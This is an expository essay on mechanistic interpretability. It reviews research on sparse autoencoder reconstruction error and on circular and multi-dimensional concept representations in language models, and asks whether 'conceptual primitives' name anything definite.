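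Across the models tested, the SAEs left 12 to 33 per cent of the content variance unexplained, but anyone who looked only at the headline figure for Qwen would have concluded that there was no dark matter. The SAEs were small, with four times as many latents as dimensions and five million training activations, so larger ones would presumably do better.

The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which latents matter. TopK can rebuild it with the same error using either one aligned latent or dozens of partly aligned ones whose other components cancel. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 such partly aligned latents in each model. Deleting one upsets the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In five models, on average 43 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest deletion effects had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to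 27 of 50 random latents. A large effect from deleting a latent therefore does not by itself show that the latent corresponds to something the model uses.

To reduce the instability, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 latents then recurred between runs. Content error fell by 34 per cent in Qwen, which still leaves about 22 per cent of the content unexplained, and by less than 5 per cent in the other models. A small penalty on latent values also made the top latents recur in GPT-2, with almost no change in reconstruction. So inadequate methods explain this instability well, but only part of the missing content.

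Not all published figures have this problem. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, content error was only 2 to 5 per cent higher than total error. It was about twice as high as total error for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times as high for Qwen Scope. Nearly all of the Qwen Scope gap disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8 per cent of activations with extreme lengths. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and skipped early tokens, so massive activations are unlikely to account for their results.

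### What an error floor would establish

The error can't stay above a floor at every dictionary size, because a dictionary with a latent for every activation would leave no error. A fitted constant therefore applies to a range of dictionary sizes, at a given L0 and with a given objective. Shi and colleagues describe the constant as an extrapolation, not a proven limit on all recovery methods.

Within that range, a floor would still be a serious problem for anyone hoping to list all of a model's features by training larger SAEs. If 18.6 per cent of the variance remains unexplained at every size that people can feasibly train, the list will stay incomplete, and completing it will require some change other than size.

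The unexplained part would be much weaker evidence that primitives are absent. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on long-tailed planted features left about 29 per cent of the variance unexplained, even though those activations were entirely sums of directions. Too low an L0 (the number of active latents) could also leave variance unexplained, at any dictionary size. The floor for Gemma 2 9B comes from SAEs with about 60 active latents, well below the roughly 200 suggested by evidence from two smaller models.

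A floor in the unexplained part would be stronger evidence if it remained with a higher L0, a different objective and a better search for the active latents. SAEs of the same kind should also show no such floor on data built from planted directions with realistic overlap. The missing part would also have to lie outside the dominant direction and affect what the model does. A floor that met all these conditions would be good evidence that sparse sums of fixed directions cannot fully describe the layer. The missing content might still be built from primitives if the model stores some of them in a form other than a single direction.

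## Whether models represent concepts in other forms

Even an ideal search for directions will miss a concept that the model stores in some other form. But a concept without a direction can be absent from a model in other ways too, and these have different consequences for primitives. Suppose a good search finds no direction for a concept. At least four things could be true:

- The model lacks the concept. Nothing in its activations tracks it, and the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it.
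- The model has the concept only as a compound, as Othello-GPT has "black" only as a combination of "mine" and whose turn it is.
- The model holds the concept in a form other than a sparse sum of directions, such as a position on a curve.
- The model behaves as if it had the concept, but nothing inside it stands for the concept.

A concept's absence from a model does not count against primitives, since a model that never learned about mortgages could still build its other concepts from basic units. Anyone who believes in primitives should also expect most concepts to be compounds. A concept represented in another form has no atom, but it could still be a basic unit with a different shape. If the model does not represent a concept at all, it has no unit of any shape for that concept.

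When a search finds no linear representation of a concept, that result alone rarely shows why. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists a study in which Merullo and colleagues examined two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. The models may never have learned the rarer relations, or they may store each executive's name separately without representing the general relation.

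### Circles for days and months

Days of the week are a natural place to look for another form, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and seven points on a straight line can't have that property. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need at least two dimensions. (Engels and Tegmark also worked on the study that split SAE errors into linear and nonlinear parts.)

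Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into two statistically independent features, like a city's latitude and longitude, or into features that are never active together, like different dog breeds. A concept that needs two numbers is two-dimensional in their sense only if it isn't reducible.

For example, four equally common points at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle are reducible. Turning them by 45 degrees makes them the corners of a square with horizontal and vertical sides, so a point's horizontal position gives no information about its vertical one. With seven evenly spaced points, no rotation makes the two positions independent, because the horizontal position always narrows the vertical one to at most two values.

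Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. One index is the minimum information, in bits, that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a single line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. Days of the week in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits on the first and 0.475 on the second, so nearly half of the points fit in the band. That share is smaller than for a typical candidate but still large.

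Engels and colleagues found their candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, and these groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two indices combined. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They could not say why they found so few other interpretable examples.

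To see whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then intervened on the activation at the word "Monday":

1. They reduced the activation to the five directions in which activations varied most across the prompts.
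2. They fitted a linear map from those five numbers to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced around it.
3. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts.

In early layers, the circle intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five main directions. That second comparison is somewhat biased towards the circle, because only the circle intervention also erased the rest of the activation, which might contain another copy of the day.

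Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers suggested that the model encodes the day in the angle. When a phrase placed an event very early or very late in a day, the activation was shifted towards the previous or the next day.

A plane from the SAE groups worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. After the intervention in layer 8, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. Intervening two layers earlier gave a lead of 2.32 with the SAE plane and about zero with the fitted plane. The SAE had therefore captured the days of the week, but across a group of latents, and someone reading those latents one at a time would have had little reason to suspect a circle.

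### One curved unit or several straight ones

Seven atoms, each pointing at one day, rebuild all seven points on the circle exactly, with one latent active at a time. The equation f(x) = A z(x) therefore still holds without treating the circle itself as a unit.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how one-dimensional features can form such a ring. They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, making it compress each list into 1,000 numbers. Each feature was the presence of one word, so it was one-dimensional by construction. Yet the directions for the twelve months lay in order around a circle.

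The cause is that some months occur together more often than others. January, for example, appears in the same passages as February and December more often than with August. If the directions for related words partly overlap, each word helps to reconstruct the others. "December" then counts as some evidence for "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that lists every month doesn't falsely indicate "Christmas".

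Overlap also allows smaller weights. Giving d features their own directions of length one takes a total squared weight of about d, but projecting them onto m shared dimensions takes only m. When Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the directions for the months became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

This weakens the statistical test for irreducibility. Suppose seven equally common features, one for each day, are never active together. In a space with enough dimensions, some direction separates any one day from the other six, so about 86 per cent of the points fit in the narrow band and the test correctly classifies the set as reducible. If the same features are confined to a plane, no line passes through more than two of them, and the share in the band falls to 29 per cent. The set now looks much less reducible, although only the number of dimensions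 has changed.

But some circles don't come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and another to classify the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so the inputs had no useful correlations. The first network still arranged numbers in a circle, and the second arranged cities in a map. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, because they represent a quantity the task requires. A presence-coding feature only indicates that something is present, as the word features do.

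Prieto and colleagues confirmed that the networks used these quantities by removing parts of the activations. The map network's accuracy was 98 per cent with its activations intact and 93 per cent when they removed everything except the city coordinates. When they removed only the coordinates, its accuracy fell to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing among four quadrants.

Both accounts predict an ordered circle, so finding one doesn't decide between them. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features are active together. Their experiments suggest two further tests. One is to remove the correlations from the training text or give the model more capacity. A circle that comes from the correlations should disappear after the first change and fade after the second, while a value code that the task requires should survive both. The other test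 is to remove everything outside the circle and see whether the model can still do the task.

The weekday experiments come close to this last test, because Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation with its average and the model still gave the answer for the new day. That favours a value code in Mistral and Llama, at least for calendar arithmetic. The correlation account fits GPT-2 better, since GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

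The two accounts can also be true of the same model. Correlations in text may put the days in a circle, and later training may teach the model to do arithmetic with that circle. The word experiment is also not a close match for a language model, because one passage can contain several months, whereas Engels and colleagues took each activation from a single word. Still, given the experiment's result, the shape of a representation alone is poor evidence that the model has a curved unit.

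### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

A concept with seven values can have seven atoms, but no particular number of atoms is right for a continuous one. Suppose an activation can lie anywhere on a circle, with all positions equally common, and an SAE covers the circle with n evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The share of the circle's variance left unexplained is then

1/2 − n sin(2π/n) / (4π).

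With one latent active at a time, the reconstruction error is 18 per cent for 4 latents, 6 per cent for 7 and 2 per cent for 12. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so a larger dictionary can always improve by dividing the circle more finely. But if two latents can be active at once, three are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. The number of latents therefore depends on the sparsity setting, and none of them is more basic than the others.

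Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how this works out in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which includes a sum of directions as the special case where every manifold is a straight ray. An SAE can then deal with a manifold in three ways:

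- Capture: a small fixed group of latents, no more than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, rebuilds every point on it.
- Shattering: separate latents cover separate stretches.
- Dilution: many latents with overlapping ranges share the work, and no small group is sufficient.

They trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer and kept those with an explained variance above 0.85. For concepts such as colours, temperatures and days, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the chosen latents together reconstructed each concept's manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs were diluting the manifolds.

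In the case of years, most of the SAEs had latents that were active on years with a particular last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE has broken up a curve. But someone looking for primitives might welcome this result, since a last digit and a decade are sensible components of a year. The pattern of activity alone can't establish whether they are also the model's components.

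Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of identifying which latents belong to the same manifold. Grouping latents by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues did, failed to separate colours, days and temperatures. This failure might explain why Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable shapes. Grouping latents using statistics on which ones are active together worked better, and also revealed a manifold nobody had looked for, representing the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. This second method is still makeshift, and Bhalla and colleagues call it unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

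Their evidence that the model uses the manifolds is weaker than the evidence for circles in calendar arithmetic. When they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. But a neural network is a continuous function, so its output should change gradually along almost any path.

They also argue that manifolds explain several earlier disappointments with SAEs. Two runs could cover the same curve with different latents, steering with one latent would push an activation off the curve, and a description of one latent would miss the overall shape. These explanations are plausible, but absorption, hedging and massive activations should also cause some of the same failures in models with only straight features. One could test the manifold explanation directly by checking whether the latents that fail to recur between runs belong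 mostly to manifolds.

### Searching for blocks instead of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, search for multi-dimensional units directly. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of, for example, three directions. For each activation, the basic version keeps the few blocks with the largest overall activity and sets the rest to zero. Within an active block, the coordinates can take any value, including negative ones. Only the choice of blocks is sparse, so one block can represent the whole curve along which a concept varies.

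On artificial sums of known manifolds, the best block for each manifold recovered an average of 93 to 97 per cent of that manifold's variance, depending on the version of the method, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. This test favours the method, which assumes that data are sums of this kind, much as a test with planted directions favours an SAE.

Fel and colleagues also studied two vision models, InceptionV1 and DINOv3. In InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, but one block covered every angle. In DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions of the activations than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions did best, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

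Some of the saving comes from specifying fewer active units. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 active atoms out of 3,000 takes about 239. But this comparison assumes that an SAE would need three active atoms for every active block, and any difference in description length depends on the coding scheme.

A block that uses three dimensions could also hold three separate features that often occur together, rather than one three-dimensional concept. Counting the dimensions in use doesn't distinguish the two cases. Engels and colleagues' test for reducibility would be a sensible addition, with the caveat about crowding.

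These results don't transfer easily to language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language would be a mismatch, and they say that other kinds of structure, such as hierarchies or changes over time, would need other kinds of unit. Their results show that an SAE can miss multi-dimensional units that another search finds, but they don't show how many such units a language model has.

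### Codes in which concepts share a direction

A search for planes or blocks can find a circular representation, because the circle has its own subspace. However, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code in which several pieces of information share the same directions at different scales.

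The number 3.72 is similar. It encodes three digits as a single point on a line, with each digit at a tenth of the scale of the one before. Reading the second digit requires subtracting the first. Because all three digits share one direction, the second has no direction of its own.

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory. Even the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in that vector, repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, so they must have stored which symbol came at each position.

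The researchers first looked for a separate subspace for each position by learning a rotation of the memory vector and assigning each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence and checked whether the network produced the correct mixture. They repeated the search for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both searches failed on the smallest networks.

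Then they noticed that the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the memory, closed gradually over the sequence in a small network. This suggested that the memory is roughly a sum

h ≈ s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …,

where eⱼ is a vector for the symbol at position j and sⱼ is a scale that depends only on the position. To change the third symbol, they subtracted the old symbol's vector at the third scale and added the new one's. They call this an onion representation, since reading it means peeling off one layer at a time. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of edit by the size of the memory.

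| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace for one position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change a symbol at its position's scale | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The failed searches are much better evidence than most null results because Csordás and colleagues ran a control. The same method succeeded on small networks that solved the task without taking their own outputs as input, so small size alone doesn't make the method fail. They also found a code that explains most of what the failed searches left unexplained.

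An SAE might reconstruct such a memory quite well with one latent for each symbol. The latent's value would then encode the symbol's position, but researchers normally read that value as how strongly a concept is present. Someone looking for "third in the sequence" would find no latent for it, and couldn't tell from a good reconstruction score that they had missed anything.

The networks in this experiment are much smaller than language models and aren't transformers, and the larger ones did learn separate subspaces for positions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks prefer linear subspaces when they have enough room. On the superposition hypothesis, language models are also short of room, so the small networks may be more relevant to them than the larger ones, but that assumption isn't justified unless someone finds an onion code in a language model.

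The results for the largest networks also show that a successful edit can't show that an account is the only correct one. Both the linear edits and the onion edit worked in these networks, so evidence for an onion code didn't rule out a linear one. For the smallest networks, the claim that positions have no subspaces depends on both the failed searches and the successful onion edit.

### Competence without a unit

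In all of these cases, something inside the network still stands for the concept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described knowledge for which nothing inside the system does. He called this knowledge "tacit", as opposed to explicit, and meant that the system has it only in the sense that it works in the right way.

One of his examples, from the 1970s, is a chess program that a rival designer criticised for thinking it should get its queen out early. The criticism was accurate enough to be useful, since an opponent could plan on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represented plenty of other things, but no part of it meant anything like "get the queen out early". The habit resulted from how the other parts worked together.

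There is also a general argument that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a system could apply a rule only by consulting an internal statement of it. The system would also need to know how to consult that statement, and if this knowledge were itself a statement, it would need a third statement to consult the second, and so on. At some point the system has to act correctly without consulting a statement. Othello-GPT, for example, has directions for "mine" and "yours", but the weights that compute whose disc is on a square need not use a further direction for each rule of capture.

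This regress shows only that some competence needs no explicit unit, which doesn't rule out primitives. Dennett's program tended to bring its queen out without an explicit unit for doing so, but it had explicit units for other things. The regress is even compatible with a model that builds all of its concepts from primitives. A primitive isn't built out of other concepts, so the weights that detect it must work without using any.

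The argument is a stronger objection to inferring from a model's behaviour that a dictionary has missed a latent. When a model handles a concept competently but the dictionary has no latent for it, researchers usually conclude that the dictionary is incomplete. But if the competence is tacit, there was no latent to find, and the null result is correct. Anyone who thinks a direction must exist because the model behaves as if it had the concept should therefore be somewhat less confident.

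Tacit competence is hard to establish, however. A successful probe doesn't rule it out, because a probe close to the output could predict early queen moves from the program's choice of move, without finding any unit that the program uses. If the program had an explicit unit for this habit, researchers should be able to alter it and see matching effects in many different situations. Without one, removing the habit might require changing how the program values pieces or how far ahead it searches, which would also change the rest of its play.

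But failing to find such a state is just another null result. Positive evidence would be an explanation of how parts with other functions produce the behaviour, along with interventions on those parts that change the behaviour as predicted. This would take a lot of work for a single concept in a language model.

### Why evidence of another form counts for more

If someone is confident that a direction exists because the model clearly uses the concept, a few failed searches with an imperfect method give them little reason to change their mind. Most of their confidence comes from assuming that the model could not use the concept without a direction.

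Evidence that a model represents a concept in another form undermines this assumption. Once Csordás and colleagues had shown that changing a symbol at the right scale has the expected effect, the small networks' success was no longer a reason to believe in a separate subspace for each position. More failed dictionaries would not have removed that reason, since a defender of linear features could always reply that the search had missed something. Evidence of another form therefore supports a claim of absence better than any number of failed searches, provided that the other form accounts for most of the behaviour and a search with a working control has found no linear copy.

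Such a claim applies only to the concept in question. The circle for weekdays is evidence that Mistral doesn't do calendar arithmetic with seven unrelated directions, but it isn't evidence about how the model represents sentiment. The circle might also be a primitive, if the model doesn't build it from other concepts and uses it to build further ones. In that case, the search for a single direction failed because the primitive is a circle.

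Language models have at least some linear features, so a failed search for another concept can't show that they have none. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists linear representations of sentiment, gender, political perspective, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places, among others, in models from several families. For some of them, researchers have changed the model's output by moving activations along the direction. These findings show that models have at least some reusable parts that are directions, but they don't show that any of these features is basic, which depends on what one means by a primitive.

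## Whether "conceptual primitive" names anything definite

A primitive, as defined so far, is a concept that a model does not build from other concepts and uses to build the rest. But "build" can mean several things, and two people who knew everything about a model could still disagree about which of its concepts are primitive, a disagreement that a better search would not settle.

### Interchangeable primitives in logic

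Propositional logic is a simple case because nothing about it is hidden. It applies connectives such as NOT, AND and OR to statements that are either true or false. Another connective, NAND, is true unless both of its statements are true. Each column below expresses the same three functions with a different set of connectives.

| Function | NOT and AND | NOT and OR | NAND alone |
|---|---|---|---|
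| NOT A | NOT A | NOT A | A NAND A |
| A AND B | A AND B | NOT (NOT A OR NOT B) | (A NAND B) NAND (A NAND B) |
| A OR B | NOT (NOT A AND NOT B) | A OR B | (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B) |

Each stock can express every function of true and false statements. AND is primitive in one stock and composite in the other two, so nobody can say whether it is really primitive without a standard for which stock is most economical. If the best stock is the one with the fewest connectives, NAND alone ties with NOR alone, which is also sufficient and is true only when both statements are false. If short formulas matter more, a larger stock is better.

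Some questions about these stocks do have definite answers. AND and OR together can't express NOT, because changing a statement from false to true never makes a formula built only from AND and OR go from true to false. So this stock is insufficient whatever one thinks about economy, and the choice is open only among the stocks that suffice.

The labels in Othello are interchangeable in the same way. Given whose turn it is, one can define "black" in terms of "mine" or the reverse. "Mine" counts as more basic in Othello-GPT only because the model has a direction for it, and that reason assumes that a primitive should be a direction.

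Defenders of primitives can reasonably reply that a model is a particular mechanism, not just a set of functions. If a chip contains only NAND gates, anyone who opens it can see which connective it uses, so looking inside a model can settle more than studying its behaviour. But the equivalents of gates in a language model are already known to be multiplications, additions and a few fixed nonlinear functions, none of which is a concept. To get from these operations to concepts, researchers have to decide which patterns of activity count as units.

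### Two lists of human concepts

The search for basic concepts in human thought is much older. Wierzbicka (2021), in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*, traces her search to Leibniz, who imagined an "alphabet of human thoughts" made up of concepts that no definition could make clearer and that give rise to all others. She proposed 14 such concepts in 1972. As linguists tested the list on more languages, it grew to 61 by 2006 and 65 by 2014, and she now considers it complete. It includes GOOD, BAD, WANT and BECAUSE. Other meanings are defined in these terms. To break something, for example, is roughly to do something to it that makes it stop being one thing.

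The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a very different view, which *The Concept Concept* (2000), a review of one of his books, describes as informational atomism. On this view, most concepts have no internal structure, and a concept is the one it is because of a lawlike connection with something in the world, not because of its links to other concepts. COW is then as basic as GOOD, and only obvious compounds such as BROWN COW have parts.

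Most theories fall somewhere between these two. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) says that most of them treat the concepts behind single words as structured. The classical example is BACHELOR, composed of UNMARRIED and MAN, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) also uses.

Suppose a dictionary for a language model had reliable latents for cows, spigots and the Golden Gate Bridge, but none for wanting or for one thing happening because of another. Someone with Fodor's list of primitives would call this a fairly successful search, while someone with Wierzbicka's would say it had found only composites.

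Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also better suited to finding the concepts on Fodor's list than Wierzbicka's 65 primes. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for 65 perpendicular directions, so a model wouldn't need superposition to store the primes. And if it built most meanings from only 65 units, many of them would be active on a typical token, while SAEs are trained to find units that are usually off. Failing to find the 65 general primes with an SAE is therefore weaker evidence against them than failing to find Fodor's thousands of specific concepts would be against his list.

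Neither proposal is about language models, and a model could have primitives that match neither list. Part of Fodor's view also fits language models poorly, because he argued that all word-sized concepts are innate (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*). A language model starts from random weights and must acquire its concepts in training.

Some linguists report a null result for one of Wierzbicka's 65 primes, HAVE PARTS. They claim that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no word for "part", which would mean that the prime is not universal. Wierzbicka replies that the Warlpiri verb for "have" expresses this meaning when its subject is a body or a thing. Her critics, Nash and Wilkins, answer that the verb means possession there too, and she objects that a body can't own its arms. Both sides know the sentences in question but disagree about whether a word that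 also has another use counts as a word for the prime. Researchers might similarly disagree about whether a latent that responds to two things counts as a latent for either.

### What it means to be built from other concepts

The two lists differ partly because they use different tests. Wierzbicka asks whether people can define a meaning in simpler terms, and Fodor asks whether a mental symbol has parts. Laurence and Margolis define a primitive concept as one without structure, but add that what it means for a concept to have structure is a further question. For a language model, "labrador is built from dog" could mean at least three things:

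- **Definition.** A speaker could explain "labrador" using "dog" and some other concepts.
- **Containment.** Whenever the model represents a labrador, the activation also contains its direction for "dog".
- **Computation.** The model works out that the text is about a labrador by first working out that it is about a dog.

These tests can classify the same concept differently. A model might identify the word "labrador" in its first layers, give it a direction perpendicular to the one for "dog", and compute only in later layers that labradors are dogs. "Labrador" would then be composite by definition but basic by the other two tests.

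The test of computation also gives an odd result if people apply it strictly. A transformer computes every activation from the tokens and their positions, so only the vocabulary entries and the positions would count as primitives. Hardly anyone searching for conceptual primitives is looking for a list of tokens. Researchers therefore need a looser test, such as counting only steps that pass through another concept, but then they have to decide what counts as a concept.

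### How fine a primitive has to be

Even a test for structure would leave open how finely to divide concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a family of breeds, and each breed might divide further into puppies and adults.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) try to state what a good dictionary should look like as a whole. They start with a set of concepts that people want to explain and a set of units to explain them with. Ideally, the concepts and units match one to one. They call a unit atomic if an explanation doesn't break it down further, so whether a unit is atomic depends on the explanation someone has chosen to give.

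Their ideal also depends on grain, as the case of dogs shows.

| Dictionary | If the target is "dog" | If the targets are the breeds |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for all dogs | One unit for one concept | One unit for many concepts |
| One latent for each breed | Many units for one concept | One unit for each concept |

Each dictionary is perfect for one target and defective for the other, although the model and the latents have not changed. Zhang and Wang accept this, and they require one concept per unit relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. People can check this requirement directly on artificial data, where the concepts are known, but for a language model they have to rely on indirect evidence such as interpretability scores.

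They also describe an ideal number of concepts for a layer. With fewer latents, a dictionary has to leave out or combine concepts, and with more, it has to contain duplicates or latents that are never active. But they assume this number and have no way to measure it in a language model. It seems more likely that the number depends on how finely concepts are divided than that each layer has one correct value.

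Zhang and Wang give some reason to doubt that stronger sparsity leads to the finest grain by itself. They measured dominance, a latent's share of the total activity on an input, in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. In 17 of 18 combinations of width and design, dominance tended to rise as fewer latents were active. They leave open whether sparser dictionaries divide concepts more finely or mostly concentrate activity in fewer latents.

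The model's behaviour can narrow the choice of grain. If changing its internal representation of "labrador" to "poodle" never affects its output, then the model doesn't use that distinction, and breeds are too fine a grain. But a model that answers questions about breeds will use the distinction for those questions and may ignore it when choosing between "it" and "they", so the right grain may differ between tasks.

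### Basic for the model or basic for the reader

A unit can also be basic in the model's computation without being a concept that anyone would recognise. For example, a program that sorts names by going through the list repeatedly might count its completed passes and use the count to decide when to stop. The count serves a simple purpose, but it isn't a property of the input names or the sorted list. Someone who tried to interpret it by looking at which lists made it large would probably find no clear pattern.

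Researchers usually describe an SAE latent from the texts on which it is most active. If a language model had a basic unit with no name and an SAE found it, the latent would probably get a poor interpretability score, and researchers might discard it. A search that keeps only interpretable latents therefore can't distinguish a model without basic units from one whose basic units have no names.

In a possibly related result, Zhang and Wang found that, across hundreds of SAEs, the latents responsible for the largest shares of activity were systematically less interpretable than the others and more often near-duplicates. If a primitive is a unit that a model uses to build many concepts, it should be among the most active, so we would expect this result if the model's basic units were hard for people to interpret. But latents that mix several correlated features would also be highly active and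 hard to interpret, and this explanation seems at least as likely given what is known about feature hedging.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, since "black" was basic for the people who first probed Othello-GPT but composite for the model. A list of primitives for human readers can help explain a decision to somebody. But a failure to find such a list is evidence about how well the model's units match human concepts, and a model could have primitives of its own that match them poorly.

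The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who take concepts to be abilities. On this view, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. A model with this ability would have the concept however its activations were organised, even if its knowledge were tacit, so researchers who search the activations for concepts would be looking in the wrong place.

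### A hypothesis that no counterexample can refute

The linear representation hypothesis has a similar problem with definitions, and people have done more to fix it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counts 5 papers that had used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

Most of this work relies on the weak form, that some features are directions. The survey argues that this form can never be refuted, because a defender can answer any feature that isn't a direction by saying it wasn't one of the "some". One could equally say that the weak form is already established for any model in which researchers have found even one feature that is a direction. Either way, it gives no reason to expect a direction for any particular concept, so a failed search neither counts against the weak form nor is supported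 by it.

The claim that a model has some conceptual primitives is weak in the same way, because any concept that turns out to be composite can be dismissed as not one of the primitives. The claim that all of a model's concepts come from a limited stock of primitives could be refuted, but only if someone specifies what the stock has to account for.

Positive evidence is also hard to generalise, because studies can use the same name for different features. The survey's example is gender, which one study tests with pairs such as "king" and "queen" and another with sentences about nurses that invite a biased guess. Results also depend on the test data. One set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

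The survey's remedy is to make each claim about one feature and to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data before testing it. Specifying the feature includes giving a measure of error, a tolerance and the feature's correct value on each input. The feature is then linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, predicts its value with an average error within the tolerance. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate, and supporting it requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

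The result can depend on the tolerance. In the Othello experiments, only "mine" and "yours" pass at a tolerance of 5 per cent error. At 30 per cent, "black" also passes in the best layer, although guessing the colour of every disc would do equally well. Setting a tolerance therefore requires knowing how well a probe could do without the feature.

Defining a primitive as a linear direction is a clear improvement because people can test the claim that a layer has no direction for the concept, so a negative result now contradicts something definite. But the definition doesn't require the feature to be basic. A composite feature with its own direction also meets it, so the definition makes linearity precise without clarifying what makes a feature primitive.

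### Different claims under one name

Fixing those four things may still not be enough, because "represented as a direction" covers several claims. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish these:

- **Displacement.** Moving from one value of a concept to another, such as from "man" to "woman", always adds about the same vector.
- **Decoding.** A weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the concept's value.
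- **Superposition.** The activation is a sum of feature directions, and the concept's direction is one of them.
- **Subspace.** The concept occupies a plane or a larger flat space, as the days of the week do.

A concept can satisfy one of these and fail another. Two features that share one number are both terms in the sum, but a linear readout recovers neither well. Conversely, a linear readout might detect "animal" by combining the directions for dogs, cats and horses, even if "animal" is not itself a term in the sum.

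The vectors in these claims are also different kinds of object, although computers store them all as lists of numbers. For example, a displacement and a probe's weights might both be (1, 1). The probe's response to the displacement is then 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1. If we measure the first coordinate in units a tenth as large, the displacement becomes (10, 1), and the weights must become (0.1, 1) to keep the probe's response to every displacement the same. The response here is still 2, but the cosine similarity falls to about 0.2. So the choice of units affects whether the two vectors point the same way, but not how the probe responds.

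A trained model comes with its own units, but in some places they are arbitrary even within the model. Attention in a transformer compares tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. At least in ordinary attention, stretching one coordinate of every query and shrinking the same coordinate of every key by the same factor leaves these products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. But it does change the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that such an angle is not a property of the function the model computes. The distance between two concepts in key space also depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights is used.

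The same change has no effect on the residual stream, where most SAEs work, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there. But changing the units of the activations an SAE is trained on can still affect which concepts it keeps. An exact sum of directions stays exact, with the same code, but the squared error changes because errors along a stretched coordinate count for more. An SAE that can't represent everything may therefore keep different concepts.

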